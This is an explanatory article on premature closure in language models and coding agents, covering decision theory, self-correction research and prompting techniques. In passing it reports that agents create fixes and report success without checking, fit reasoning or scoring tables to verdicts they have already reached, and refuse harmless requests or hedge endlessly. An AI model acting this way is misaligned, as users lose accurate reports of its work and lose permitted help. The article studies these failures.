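# Why language models jump to a verdict, and whether they can be made to weigh tradeoffs first

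## What it means for a model to reach a verdict too early

Premature closure means settling on a conclusion before examining the information or alternatives that could change it. The term comes from medicine, where it describes a doctor stopping at the first diagnosis that seems to fit. Researchers and programmers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these models for recommendations and increasingly let them carry out the work too. A model's verdict is the answer, recommendation or choice it gives. A small programming example shows several ways a verdict can come too early.

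A programmer tells an assistant that a web page listing customers and their orders loads slowly. The assistant immediately recommends a database index, which lets the database find a customer's orders without scanning the whole table, and supplies clean code to create it. This example follows one in *Pitfalls of premature closure with LLM assisted coding* (2025), a software engineer's essay on shayon.dev. The real problem may be a loop that fetches the list of customers and then sends the database another query for each one. Programmers call this an N+1 query, because listing 10 customers takes 11 queries and listing 100 takes 101. An index makes each query faster, so the page improves a little, but the loop remains. The loop is also easy to miss. *Vibe Coding Needs Telemetry*, a developer's post from March 2026, describes a case where the code looked clean and the pattern was visible only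 in a log of the running program, which showed repeated requests for the same few resources.

Suppose the programmer has told the assistant only that the page is slow. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to choose the right answer, in this case the number of queries. Thinking harder about the request will not produce that number, so the assistant has to ask for it or explain how to measure it.

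If the programmer has pasted in all the code, including the loop, the assistant has the facts but may still consider only one option, recommending the index without mentioning that the loop could be rewritten.

Reasoning that does not affect the answer is harder to spot. An assistant might write a careful page comparing an index, a rewritten loop and a cache, then recommend the index. It might have recommended the index whatever the comparison contained, and nobody can tell from reading the finished reply. To find out, a researcher has to interrupt or alter the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes.

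Finally, an assistant with access to the project might act before checking, by creating the index and reporting success without opening the file that builds the page. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "premature commitment" for an agent editing code or submitting its work before it has examined the relevant evidence. They point out that an edit can look right to an agent that has read only the function it is changing, even though reading other code that calls the function would have changed its judgment.

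These failures often occur together, but fixing one does not always fix the others. For example, an assistant asked for three alternatives may well offer three guesses about a page it has not looked at.

### The medical term and its move to language models

Doctors were studying the problem decades before large language models existed. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, asked physicians, residents and medical students to write complete problem lists from three case abstracts, and found that premature closure was frequent at every level of training. Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, used a computer algorithm to audit patients' records. The diagnostic conclusion seemed unjustified in 24 of 35 cases. Other physicians had accepted these conclusions without question,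 and they influenced later treatment.

The standard definition of premature closure, or reaching a verdict too early, is "the failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis was reached". It comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005), which examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death. Premature closure was the most common cause, and lack of knowledge was an uncommon one.

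That definition concerns alternatives, while other medical writers emphasize information. The glossary of *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020) describes a diagnostic process that ends before the doctor has all the relevant information, and a 2025 review, *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, describes accepting a diagnosis without sufficient information. Either failure can occur without the other, since a doctor can have every test result but consider only one disease, or weigh five diseases but choose one without the decisive test.

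Medical researchers also disagree about whether premature closure explains an error or only describes it. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 students 12 written cases, some of which had a striking but misleading detail at the beginning or the end. Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 with it at the end and 0.11 with it at the beginning. Only the early detail made students read significantly faster (0.44 seconds per word, compared with 0.49 without it), which the researchers interpret as direct evidence of premature closure. However, they attribute the errors to the misleading detail and regard the closure as a result of the confidence it inspired. They may have enlarged the effect by asking students to work quickly and telling them that first impressions are often correct.

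In a reply titled *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) agrees that premature closure is a convenient label for how someone arrives at a wrong diagnosis. Norman adds that a detail pointing towards another disease ought to raise the probability of that disease, as it would in a purely statistical calculation, so being swayed by it does not prove bias. The order of the details would not affect such a calculation. The experiment is weak evidence of an order effect because the difference in accuracy between early and late details was not statistically significant, though the reading times are better evidence.

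*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) was early in applying the term "premature closure" to language models, using it for a model that settles on one plausible-sounding conclusion without properly considering other diagnoses. The shayon.dev essay applies the term to programming, where it is mainly the programmer who stops looking, because the model's first suggestion looks so presentable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), by Handler, Bedi and Shah at Stanford, defines it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty".

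*CLIMB* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose patients with several conditions at once, uses Graber and colleagues' definition of the term but warns that it does not identify the mechanism of a model's failure. A hurried doctor and a language model may both stop at the first likely disease for unrelated reasons, so a remedy that works for the doctor may do nothing for the model.

### How models write and agents act

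A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), where x is the prompt and y_1, …, y_{t−1} are the tokens it has written so far. It then draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Once the model has written "add an index", every later sentence continues a text that already recommends an index. The model can still reverse itself later, but a paragraph on tradeoffs written after the verdict cannot have helped produce it.

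Chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before giving its final answer. The model conditions its answer on that text, so the working can affect the answer. The reasoning budget is the amount of this text that a user or developer requests or allows, and many products offer it as an "effort" setting.

A model's chain of thought can affect its answer, but often it does not. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a small open model, Qwen3-4B, at points along its chain of thought and made it answer. Its answer changed along the way in only 32% of queries, and after the last change it wrote another 760 tokens on average. An answer that never changes may have been right from the start. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a clearer failure. On one task, an open model gave an answer that violated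 the question's own premise in 85–100% of attempts, and a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens did not fix this.

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's own coding agent does this. The model receives a request, calls a tool such as a file search, observes the result, updates its plan and repeats until it has something to return. The full record of these steps on one task is called a trajectory. Early guesses matter more here because they determine which files the agent opens, and so which facts it has when it guesses next. Xu and colleagues divide an agent's actions into those that gather information, such as reading a file or running a diagnostic command, and those that commit the agent, such as editing code or submitting the finished work. Counting the slow page's queries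 is the first kind of action, and creating the index is the second, because it commits the agent to a diagnosis.

A model by itself only produces text. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms in its guidance on testing agents, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) shows that usage has not settled. A scaffold can also restrict what an agent may do. In plan mode, for example, the agent can investigate and propose a plan but cannot edit files until the user allows it.

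A coding model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold it runs in. Before adding any checks of their own, Xu and colleagues ran two models on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, and measured Pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. GPT-5-mini solved 56.2% in a scaffold called mini-swe-agent and 40.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. MiniMax-M2.5 scored almost the same in both (75.8% and 74.8%).

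### What counts as a good decision

Judging whether a verdict came too early requires a standard for a good verdict, and studies of decision quality use several. The simplest is correctness, meaning that the code passes its tests or the diagnosis matches the confirmed one. Some researchers change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and check that the verdict stays the same. Others score how many of the relevant considerations the model covered.

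Another approach is to ignore the reasoning and judge only what the user ends up with. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. *CAVEAT* (2026) judges shopping agents by whether they choose the best product for the user. A test of how thoroughly the agents searched would have passed 23 episodes in which an agent found that product and then rejected it because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged a fact. The most common mistake was confusing the list price with the price payable.

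An assistant can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. One that recommends an index for every slow page is perfectly consistent, and one that lists a dozen possible causes does well on coverage, but either may still miss the loop.

Medical tests show the same gap. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases and had them request the clinical data they wanted. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 68.1% overall accuracy. Yet 91% of the written reasoning samples from the 17 models that showed their reasoning in full met a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.9 out of 10 for its reasoning but 56.4% for accuracy.

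The researchers' abstract calls reasoning scores "decorrelated" from accuracy, which is an overstatement, since the correlation across models was 0.56. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a pass mark nearly every sample meets cannot separate good verdicts from bad ones. Models also reached correct diagnoses without weighing the alternatives. They averaged 66.6% for the diagnosis but only 43.6% for their handling of competing diagnoses.

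Consistency is just as unreliable a guide, because an agent can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions. The number of steps it took varied 28% less from run to run when they told it partway through to commit to a reasoning strategy than when they inserted neutral filler of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither.

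### Quick verdicts and endless hedging

A quick verdict is often correct. According to shayon.dev, the index "might be perfectly adequate". Doctors who match a patient to a familiar pattern are right most of the time, according to *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, but they risk neglecting how common or rare each disease is. Mehta and Datta therefore call early settling "premature" only when it prevents a useful revision. Of the 94 questions in their main analysis, the agent answered 62 correctly in at least eight runs out of ten. It got another 21 wrong nearly every time, mostly with the same answer. Its internal states looked about equally settled in both groups, so an observer who sees that an agent has settled early learns very little about whether it should have.

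Delay can also be a mistake. One example in medicine is omission bias, in which a doctor judges possible harm from acting as worse than the same harm from doing nothing, and so may withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient who needs it. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe similar failures in language models: refusing a harmless request because it contains the word "kill", calling an outside tool for a question the model could answer unaided, and using a thousand tokens to answer 2 + 3. They group these with overconfident errors because in both cases the model misjudges its own competence.

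An assistant that responds to the slow page by listing eleven possible causes and advising the user to consult a specialist has avoided premature closure but hasn't solved the problem. Caution can also reduce accuracy when a good answer is available. In the Stanford tests, Handler and colleagues found that a prompt urging models to abstain when unsure made Grok 3 less accurate on the questions that had a right answer.

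## When more deliberation should help, in theory

An assistant can deliberate before recommending the index by gathering new information, for example by counting the page's queries, or by thinking longer about what it already knows. Decision theory treats these separately because a good check can settle a question that thinking alone would leave open, and more thinking can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

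### What a check is worth

In the 1960s decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of a piece of information before anyone has it, based on what it might change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missing index is the obvious cause of the slow page, but there is a 30% chance that the real cause is something else. Acting on the wrong cause would waste 10 hours, and half an hour of reading the query log would be enough to find out whether the index is the cause. Acting at once would then waste 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours on average. Checking first takes half an hour, so it saves 2.5 hours on average.

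In general, a check that settles the matter is worth doing when p × L > c, where p is the chance of being wrong, L is the loss from being wrong and c is the effort checking takes. Here the break-even point is 0.5 / 10, or 5%. A programmer who is 97% sure that the index is the answer should add it without checking.

Real checks can miss the problem. If the log showed the loop only 60% of the time, perhaps because the test database holds too few customers, checking first would take an average of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.7 hours. That is still less than the 3 hours expected without the check, but the break-even point rises to about 8%. A check that cannot change the decision, such as timing the page again to confirm that it is slow, is worth nothing.

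The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. If the programmer could try the index on a test copy and remove it, losing only 20 minutes if it failed, acting at once would lose six minutes on average, so the half-hour check wouldn't be worth doing.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this calculation into a procedure for a model that must either ask the user a question or act. The model holds a set of beliefs b, which give a probability b(θ) to each possible state of affairs θ. The value of acting now is that of the best available action a:

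V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

U(θ, a) is how well action a turns out if θ is true. The value of a question q is the average value of acting after hearing the answer, minus the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here y is a possible answer and b_y is what the model's belief would be after receiving it. The model asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the time it takes to ask, and acts when no question is worth the time. For the slow page, V(b) is −3 hours and the value after a perfect check is 0, so the check is worth 3 hours, or 2.5 after subtracting the half hour it takes.

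A common alternative is for the model to keep asking questions until it reaches a set confidence, such as 90%, but this ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested both methods on a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10, so the same doubt justified more questions about the disease. When each question deducted 0.01 points, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across all their tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

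However, the method relies on the model's own estimates. A model that is wrongly 99% sure of the index will calculate that a check saves 0.1 hours and takes 0.5, and will skip it. The method therefore does little to keep an overconfident model from settling on an answer too early. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. For example, a count of 101 queries means little until the assistant also knows that the page lists 100 customers.

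### When thinking again makes the answer worse

An ideal reasoner never expects to lose by receiving free information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Reconsidering the same facts carries no such guarantee for a fallible model. The expected gain is:

[(1 − a) × f − a × s] × L − c

Here a is the chance that the first answer is right, f is the chance of fixing a wrong answer, s is the chance of spoiling a right one, L is again the loss from a wrong answer, and c is now the time spent on the extra thinking. Suppose the assistant's first diagnosis of the slow page is right 70% of the time, and that when it reconsiders, it fixes 20% of its wrong diagnoses and spoils 10% of its right ones (all invented numbers). Its accuracy rises by 6 percentage points from the fixes and falls by 7 from the spoiled answers. If a wrong diagnosis wastes 10 hours, reconsidering wastes an average of six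 minutes, not counting the time spent thinking. The assistant is twice as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, but it starts with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

This happens with real models. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models answer the same questions twice. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo first got 93.6% right (a). On the second attempt it fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers (f) and spoiled only 3.2% of its right ones (s). The fixes added 1.5 points but the spoiled answers removed 3.0, so accuracy fell to 92.1%. The much weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct improved from 71.0% to 78.1%. These models are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any model. Reconsidering raises accuracy only when f / s is greater than a / (1 − a), so the more accurate the first answers are,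 the higher f / s has to be. GPT-4 Turbo needed a ratio of nearly 15, and its ratio was about 7.5.

Telling a model to be more critical does not necessarily improve the ratio of wrong answers fixed to right answers lost. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors in its answers, the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, averaged over three tests, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. With a prompt that encouraged confidence, the model fixed fewer wrong answers and kept more right ones.

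In a follow-up, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that if the two rates stay constant, accuracy settles at f / (f + s) after many rounds, whatever the starting accuracy. By that formula, GPT-4 Turbo would fall towards 88% on the school problems, and Llama3-8B-Instruct would rise towards 84%. The predicted curves closely fitted five rounds of real answers. But the theory covers separate rounds of answering, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether anything similar holds within one long chain of thought.

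Newer work suggests that a model needs longer replies to tell good revisions from bad ones. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict when the model would correct a wrong answer. They then tested whether the same probe could predict when the model would abandon a right one. With replies cut off at 96 tokens, it had modest success in all three models, which points to a shared tendency to change the answer. With 1,024 tokens, the probe for Qwen3-4B did no better than chance. If that result holds more widely, the trade-off between fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones may be partly a product of short replies.

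### Deciding when to stop, and what to leave open

Reasoning about how much to reason is called metareasoning. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999) summarizes a chapter by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that identifies two kinds of pointless computation: computation that takes more time than the gain justifies, and computation that cannot make a difference. Comparing fixes is the second kind if the comparison could not have changed the assistant's recommendation.

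Working out how much to think can itself take a lot of thinking. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that choosing the best deliberation and information-gathering steps is computationally hard in three settings. Most real metareasoning systems would have to handle these settings as special cases. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* starts from the fact that an agent cannot carry out every computation relevant to its choice. In practice, designers therefore use rules of thumb, such as a fixed reasoning budget or a required check before any edit.

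One such rule, called least commitment, comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to find sequences of actions leading to a goal. Under this rule, the program puts off any decision that the task does not yet force. For example, if a loop must be rewritten and the documentation updated before a release, the planner records that both must come before the release and leaves their order open. It also records which later steps depend on which earlier ones, so it can detect when a new step would undo previous work.

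The benefit is a smaller search. A plan that takes ten choices has 59,049 possible paths with three options per choice, but only 1,024 with two. However, the planner must keep checking that the loosely ordered steps still fit together, which takes longer as the plan grows.

The simplest of these planners assumed complete knowledge of the starting situation, but a coding agent has to find out why a page is slow. This gives it a further reason to wait before editing, because the next file it reads may change the diagnosis. Waiting has little value when the edit is easy to undo, or when nothing the agent could still read would change its decision.

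### Why models might settle early

One explanation of early verdicts is that a model continues whatever it has already written, including a hasty recommendation. If this is the main cause, a model should choose much better when it compares fixes before naming one than when it names one and then compares, and an error planted early in a chain of thought should usually persist to the end.

The evidence so far does not favor the prediction about planted errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested could recover from errors inserted into its reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, the ordinary models Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as well as QwQ 32B Preview, a model trained specifically to reason. Mathematical errors may be easier to catch than hasty recommendations, because a wrong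 step often contradicts a number in the question, while a hasty recommendation may not contradict anything in the text. For example, one model caught its mistake because the problem gave a discount of 30%, not 50%.

In theory, writing one word at a time does not by itself force a model into bad answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that people also produce one word at a time, and any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities. They add that this argument ignores computation. That matters for verdicts, because a model that answers in its first few words has had less computation to draw on than one that works through the problem first.

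Models may instead have learned not to revise their answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) conjectures that they seldom correct themselves mid-answer because their training text contains few examples of a mistake followed immediately by its correction. Writers usually delete their mistakes. If so, training on visible corrections should help, even though the model still writes one token at a time.

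A second explanation is the rewards used in training. If training rewards a correct answer or a working patch but never "I can't tell" or "nothing needs changing", a model should learn to produce something every time. This predicts an action bias, meaning a tendency to act when doing nothing would be right, and experiments have found one in coding agents. It also predicts that changing the reward will change the behavior. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports that second prediction. When models were rewarded for saying "I don't know", the size of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

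Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, may add to the pressure. Most give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best policy under this rule, because it always scores zero, while a guess might be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which scores a patch by whether it passes the tests.

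Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with confidence p, the expected score from answering is then p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so an assistant that is 70% sure of the index has an expected score of −2 points for recommending it. If scoring is the cause, models developed under rules like this should abstain more, and at the right times.

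The benchmark explanation accounts for guessing instead of abstaining, but it does not explain why an agent edits code too soon. SWE-bench does not penalize an agent for reading ten more files before it writes the patch, and if the extra reading makes a correct patch more likely, the scoring favors it. An agent that edits too soon therefore loses points, so the cause must be something else, perhaps limits on time or steps. The proof also leaves out underspecified requests, because Kalai and colleagues set aside errors that depend on context missing from the prompt.

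### The analogy with fast and slow thinking

Many people explain early verdicts by comparing models with human minds. Dual-process theory divides human thought into System 1, which is fast and automatic and relies on shortcuts that produce biases, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and can override System 1 when a person makes the effort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the theory's modern form to work by Wason, Evans and others from the 1970s onward. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but a little algebra shows that it costs 5.

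In the analogy, an immediate reply corresponds to System 1 and a long chain of thought to System 2. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) draws this parallel but reports mixed evidence from earlier studies. Those studies found that more reasoning can reduce bias, but that models that reason at length still make systematic errors, which do not always resemble human ones. Psychologists also dispute dual-process theory, so it is a weak basis for claims about language models.

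*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains deliberation without the second system. It treats deliberation as producing a long chain of thought, a learned habit like any other. If that is right, extra thinking should help most where a model has learned a useful way to think, as with algebra, but there is no reason to expect it to remove biases in general.

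*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) draws a general, testable prediction from the two-system analogy. If a chain of thought works like human deliberation, bias should shrink as a model reasons more. A researcher can measure how far an irrelevant detail, such as a stray number, moves a model's choice at different amounts of reasoning. In Kraishan's test of seven models, the effect of such details did not reliably shrink with more reasoning.

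## Prompts and workflows that delay the verdict

Longer reasoning does not reliably remove bias, so most techniques for delaying a verdict specify what the model should do before it answers. Some are prompts that anyone can type. Others are workflows that split the work into stages, use several copies of a model, or stop an agent from editing files until it has investigated.

A common software decision shows how these prompts and workflows work. An online shop has jobs that can run in the background, such as sending receipts. The team can keep the waiting jobs in a table in its existing database (a job queue), or it can install a message broker, a separate server that passes messages between programs. Asked only "Database queue or message broker for our background jobs?", a model might well recommend the broker because it is built for this purpose and will cope with growth. On another run,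 it might recommend the database because it is simpler. Both replies sound sensible, but the prompt leaves out how many jobs there are and who would look after the broker.

### Criteria, options and reasons first

A model that picks the broker first can then pick criteria that favor brokers, so that its reasoning never affects the answer. To prevent this, a user can ask for the criteria before naming the options:

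> We are a team of five and need to run background jobs for an online shop. Before we discuss any products, list the four criteria that should matter most and weight each from 1 to 5.

The options then go in a second message, because a model that already has them can choose criteria that favor one. The criteria may still be generic. "Scalability", for example, is of little use to the team unless the prompt includes some facts about its traffic.

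Another prompt targets the habit of considering only one option:

> Give me four options that work in different ways, including one that needs no new software. Make the strongest honest case for each. Do not recommend one yet.

A team considering a message broker could ask the model for four options that "work in different ways", with the strongest case for each, before it recommends one. The options might include a queue run by the team's cloud provider, which would remove most of the work of maintaining a broker. Without "work in different ways", the model could list four brands of message broker. Asking for the strongest case makes it harder for the model to offer one serious option and three weak ones. The prompt doesn't supply missing facts, so all four cases may rest on the same wrong guess about traffic.

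A third prompt puts the reasons before the verdict:

> Reply in this order: the facts you relied on, the assumptions you made, the main tradeoff, your recommendation.

Reasons can influence a recommendation only if the model writes them first. Developers whose software reads the reply can enforce this order by placing the field for reasons above the field for the verdict in the output format. The idea comes from chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. Kojima and colleagues showed the same year that "Let's think step by step" could prompt similar reasoning without any examples.

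Putting the reasons before the verdict allows them to affect it but doesn't guarantee that they will. Many current models also write a chain of thought before the visible reply, so they may have chosen a verdict before filling in the reply's first field.

Once the team has criteria and options, the model can score each option against the criteria. All the numbers in this table are invented. Weights and scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score is better.

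| Criterion | Weight | Database queue | Message broker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little extra maintenance | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| An order and its jobs are saved together or not at all | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Copes with peak load | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Other programs can receive the same messages | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 52 | 50 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results gives the database a narrow win. If the team expects a busy holiday season and raises the weight of peak load from 3 to 4, the broker wins 55 to 54. A change in one score can also reverse the ranking. If a cloud provider ran the broker, the broker's maintenance score might rise from 2 to 3, and it would win 54 to 52 with the original weights.

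The totals are therefore less useful than knowing which changes would reverse the ranking. The team should find out its peak load and the price of a hosted broker before choosing. A user can ask the model, "What is the smallest change to one weight or score that would reverse the ranking?"

A model can also fill in the table to fit a verdict it has already reached. If it favors the broker, it can add a fifth criterion, "room to grow", with a weight of 3 and the same scores as peak load. The broker then wins 65 to 58. The table now counts the same advantage twice, even though each entry looks reasonable and the arithmetic is correct.

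Fixing the criteria and weights before anyone names the options makes it harder for the model to fit the table to a verdict it has already reached. A team can also change a few scores and ask for a new recommendation. If the model still recommends its original choice when the revised table clearly favors another option, its verdict did not depend on the table.

### Formal scoring methods

The table is a small example of Question-Option-Criteria, a method from the study of design decisions. It breaks a decision into a question, the possible answers and the criteria for judging them, then usually picks the option with the highest weighted sum. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) describes a system in which several model agents apply the method, each representing a different stakeholder. For the job queue, one agent might represent the developers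 and another the people who get called when a server fails. Each agent proposes options and criteria, and the system merges the lists before the agents weight and score them. If one agent's scores differ sharply from the others', the team can see where they disagree.

Jansen and Pehlke argue that this makes decisions traceable, since ordinary arithmetic replaces part of the model's hidden reasoning. The final sum is traceable, but the model still produces the scores, and the table doesn't show why it gave the broker a 2 for maintenance.

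The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, replaces direct guesses at the weights with comparisons between pairs of criteria. Suppose the model judges low maintenance twice as important as peak load, and peak load twice as important as sharing messages with other programs. If it also judges low maintenance four times as important as sharing, the three answers agree, and the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. In general, for m criteria:

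w_i = (1/m) Σ_j ( M_ij / Σ_k M_kj )

M_ij is how many times as important criterion i is as criterion j. The formula divides each entry in the comparison table by its column total, then averages across the row. The same kind of comparison can also score the options.

The method also checks whether the comparisons contradict each other. Suppose the model instead judges sharing twice as important as low maintenance. Its preferences now run in a circle, and the three weights come out equal. The consistency ratio measures the problem:

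CR = (λ − m) / ((m − 1) × R)

λ is the largest eigenvalue of the comparison table, which equals m when all the comparisons agree. R is the average value of (λ − m) / (m − 1) for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria. In the circular case λ is 3.5, so the ratio is about 0.43, far above the usual limit of 0.1.

People find these comparisons difficult too. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) asked small groups of law students to apply the method to legal questions, then discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. They wrote three versions of the procedure for models: one long instruction, a three-step conversation, and a team of agents that each handle one step.

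A low ratio shows only that the comparisons are consistent with one another. A model biased toward recommending the broker can consistently overrate the importance of peak load and still get a low ratio. The method also doesn't address missing facts, since a model can compare criteria consistently without information on how many jobs the shop runs.

### Arguing against the favorite

Other prompts start from a favored answer and look for reasons to reject it. Psychologists developed several of them for people. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, traces them to work such as a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston on "considering the opposite", in which people look for reasons why their first judgment might be wrong. Applied to the job queue, the prompt could be:

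> You recommended the broker. Now make the best case for the database queue, using only facts I have given you. Then say whether any of them should change your recommendation.

Asking a language model to argue against its first answer is meant to make it consider a second option. But a model can write a persuasive case for almost anything, so a good argument against the first answer is only weak evidence that the answer was wrong. Restricting the model to stated facts helps a little.

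A premortem asks for an explanation of a failure that has not happened. In the management version, which *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025) summarizes, a team imagines that its project has failed, proposes causes and plans how to prevent them. Hills connects the technique to "prospective hindsight", which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington studied in 1989, and to a 2007 article by Gary Klein. A version for the job queue is:

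> It is a year from now and we regret choosing the database queue. Give the three most likely causes, and for each one something we could check this week. Then do the same for the broker.

The checks can expose missing information. Without them, the model may produce generic disasters such as "it did not scale". It also matters to run the exercise on both options, because any choice looks bad when only its failures are discussed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a similar prompt that has the model work through two scenarios, one of them set a year ahead, when the forecast event has definitely happened.

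The simplest prompt in this group is "Could you be wrong?", asked after the model has answered. Hills argues that a model's first reply may leave out relevant knowledge the model has, such as the evidence against a popular theory, and that the question brings this knowledge into the conversation, where the model can use it. The approach resembles an experiment in which Herzog and Hertwig had people consider why their estimate might be wrong, make a second estimate and combine the two.

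In Hills's demonstrations with ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, the question drew out biases and omissions in the model's first replies. But those replies were already biased, unfounded or incomplete, so the demonstrations do not show how the question affects a sound answer. A model can say "yes, I could be wrong" about anything, and reconsidering can spoil a right answer as well as fix a wrong one. Hills suggests following up by asking for all the ways the answer could be wrong. A more demanding version is:

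> Could you be wrong? List specific errors or omissions, say which would change your recommendation, and keep it if none would.

The timing of a critique affects what it can achieve. In *InvThink* (2025), the model lists possible harms, their consequences and ways to limit them before it writes an answer, so the list can shape the answer. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans that contain hidden failures, likewise tests a prompt that adds structured checks before the model writes its plan. Self-Refine, an earlier method, has the model criticize a finished draft instead. The draft gives the critique something definite to examine, but it already contains a verdict that the model may defend.

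### Finding the fact that would change the answer

None of those prompts can tell a model the shop's peak load, but a model can say which fact it needs:

> What one fact, if you learned it, would make you recommend the other option? How could we find it out?

The idea resembles "double crux", a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality that Duncan Sabien described in 2017. Two people who disagree look for a crux, a factual question whose answer would change both their minds.

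Models may be poor at naming their own cruxes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, forecast 59 college basketball games in March 2026, nine times each. The researchers gave the same model all the scouting reports behind the forecasts and asked it to predict which factual questions the forecasts would disagree on. They then compared every pair of forecasts to find the actual disagreements. For one game, the model predicted that the forecasts would disagree about free throws, but they disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

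Reber and colleagues grouped questions that meant the same thing and found that only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Randomly relabeling the questions would have given 39.2%, so the predictions were about different matters from the real disagreements. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the gap by about a third.

The study counts every crux equally, so some that the model missed may have mattered little. It covers forecasts of yes-or-no events, and Reber and colleagues leave open how to find cruxes in plans and code changes. Still, the study is a reason not to rely on a single reply to the missing-fact prompt.

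Comparing many replies works better because it reveals assumptions that the model did not mention. A team could ask about the job queue ten times, in separate conversations, and compare the reasons. If some replies assume 50 jobs a second and others 5,000, the team knows to measure its job rate. In the basketball forecasts, five of the nine runs produced 61% of the distinct cruxes found across all nine. This approach cannot reveal an assumption that every reply shares, such as that someone on the team can run a broker.

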